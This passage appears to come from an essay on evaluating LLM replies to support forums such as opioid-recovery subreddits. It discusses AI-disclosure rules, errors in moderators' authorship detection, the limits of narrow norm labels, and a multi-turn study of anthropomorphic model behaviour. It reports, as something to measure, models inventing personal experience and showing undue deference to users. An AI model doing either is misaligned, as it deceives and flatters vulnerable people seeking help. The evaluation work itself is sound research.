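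r/Suboxone has a rule that encourages people to disclose AI use, but Mittal and colleagues left it out because testing it would require data on how people actually post. That is reasonable, since nobody had posted the GPT-4 replies. But it means that the list of norms omits a posted rule that deals directly with AI. A person who posted GPT-4's story about quitting Suboxone as their own would be doing the opposite of what the rule encourages.

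Support forums are less likely than other forums to have rules about AI. In *AI Rules?*, they make up 4% of the subreddits with an AI rule and 10% of those with only other rules. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that members of support forums may already agree about AI and not need a written rule. Another possible reason is that 57% of AI rules concern images or art, while people in support forums mostly exchange text. Either way, the lack of a rule is weak evidence that members would welcome AI-written replies.

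### The cost of guessing who wrote a post

Moderators who enforce a ban on AI-generated posts have to guess whether an AI wrote a post, and they sometimes guess wrong. Gilbert writes that r/AskHistorians moderators used to evaluate expertise and "now we also evaluate humanity". Members increasingly accuse each other of using AI. They often accuse English learners, people with disabilities and real experts, including a famous historian who had long taken part in the forum. The moderators have also banned real people by mistake. They now remove public accusations, allow some AI use and let people appeal.

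Gilbert gives no figures for r/AskHistorians, but other moderators have had similar problems. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts told Lloyd and colleagues that one detection tool flagged every poem as AI-written. Adding "sounds human" to the list of norms could bring the same errors into the conformity rate and lower it for forums where many people write in a second language.

The AI in Reddit's Rules Hub raises the same issue. According to Android Authority, moderators can set it either to flag suspected violations for review or to remove them automatically. Flagging seems the better choice for enforcing a ban on AI writing, because moderators can check with the author before they act.

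### Making narrow labels more useful

A narrow label can still be useful, but researchers should describe accurately what it measures. For example, they could report that the judge found claims of personal experience in 30% of replies. Saying that 30% of replies "met the community's expectation of lived experience" would make the same result sound like an achievement.

Narrow labels can also help experts decide what to read. Nobody is likely to read all 17,341 opioid-recovery replies, but experts could start with those that both claim personal experience and recommend a dose. They should also read some random replies, because a harmful reply may pass every check. For example, experts could read 200 random replies from the gardening forum and decide whether each is acceptable overall.

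| | Acceptable | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every norm | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Breaks at least one norm | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The conformity rate is 85%, but only 75% of the replies are acceptable, and 30 of the 50 harmful replies follow every norm. One of the 10 acceptable replies that break a norm might be a blunt warning that a plant is poisonous to cats. Mittal and colleagues' experts could have produced a table like this if they had also recorded an overall verdict on each reply.

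An LLM judge could assess whether a reply is appropriate as well as whether it has a certain feature. For example, it could check whether the reply endorses a risky plan, rather than whether it validates the person. Some of these questions are much easier for a judge than others. The ratings of the judge that Huang and colleagues tested matched people's ratings closely on invented personal details but much less closely on undue deference to the user. A judge for false claims of experience therefore already seems practical, while a judge for excessive agreement would need much more checking by people.

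### Testing longer conversations

The opioid study has one reply per post, so it can't measure how a model behaves when someone writes back. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this for 14 humanlike behaviors, including expressing empathy and claiming to have a body or a personal history. Gemini 1.5 Pro played a user and held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. Three LLM judges labeled the replies for 13 of the behaviors, and a behavior counted as present if at least two judges found it. The remaining behavior, use of first-person pronouns, was measured with a simple count.

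For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A single-turn test would have missed those appearances. If a rare behavior were equally likely in every turn, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the first turn, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more humanlike as they talked.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to show humanlike behavior if the previous one had. This could be because the model builds on what it has already written, or because some topics prompt such behavior throughout a conversation. The opening messages encouraged it with questions such as what the model had most enjoyed as a child, so the results don't show how common these behaviors are in ordinary use. The models are now several generations old.

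The researchers then checked whether the behaviors affected people. They had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted to be either more or less humanlike. On a five-point scale of how human the system seemed, the more humanlike version scored 4.0 on average and the other 3.25. Studies of community norms could use a similar test, for example by asking people in recovery whether replies labeled as hopeful make them feel more hopeful.

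A similar simulation for the opioid forums could have someone return after cutting their dose and describe new symptoms. Researchers could then check whether the model's reply takes account of its earlier advice and corrects it if necessary. But five turns can't show whether members come to trust a regular contributor over several months, or whether they keep posting once they learn that the contributor is an AI. To find that out, researchers would need to follow a real community with its members' consent.
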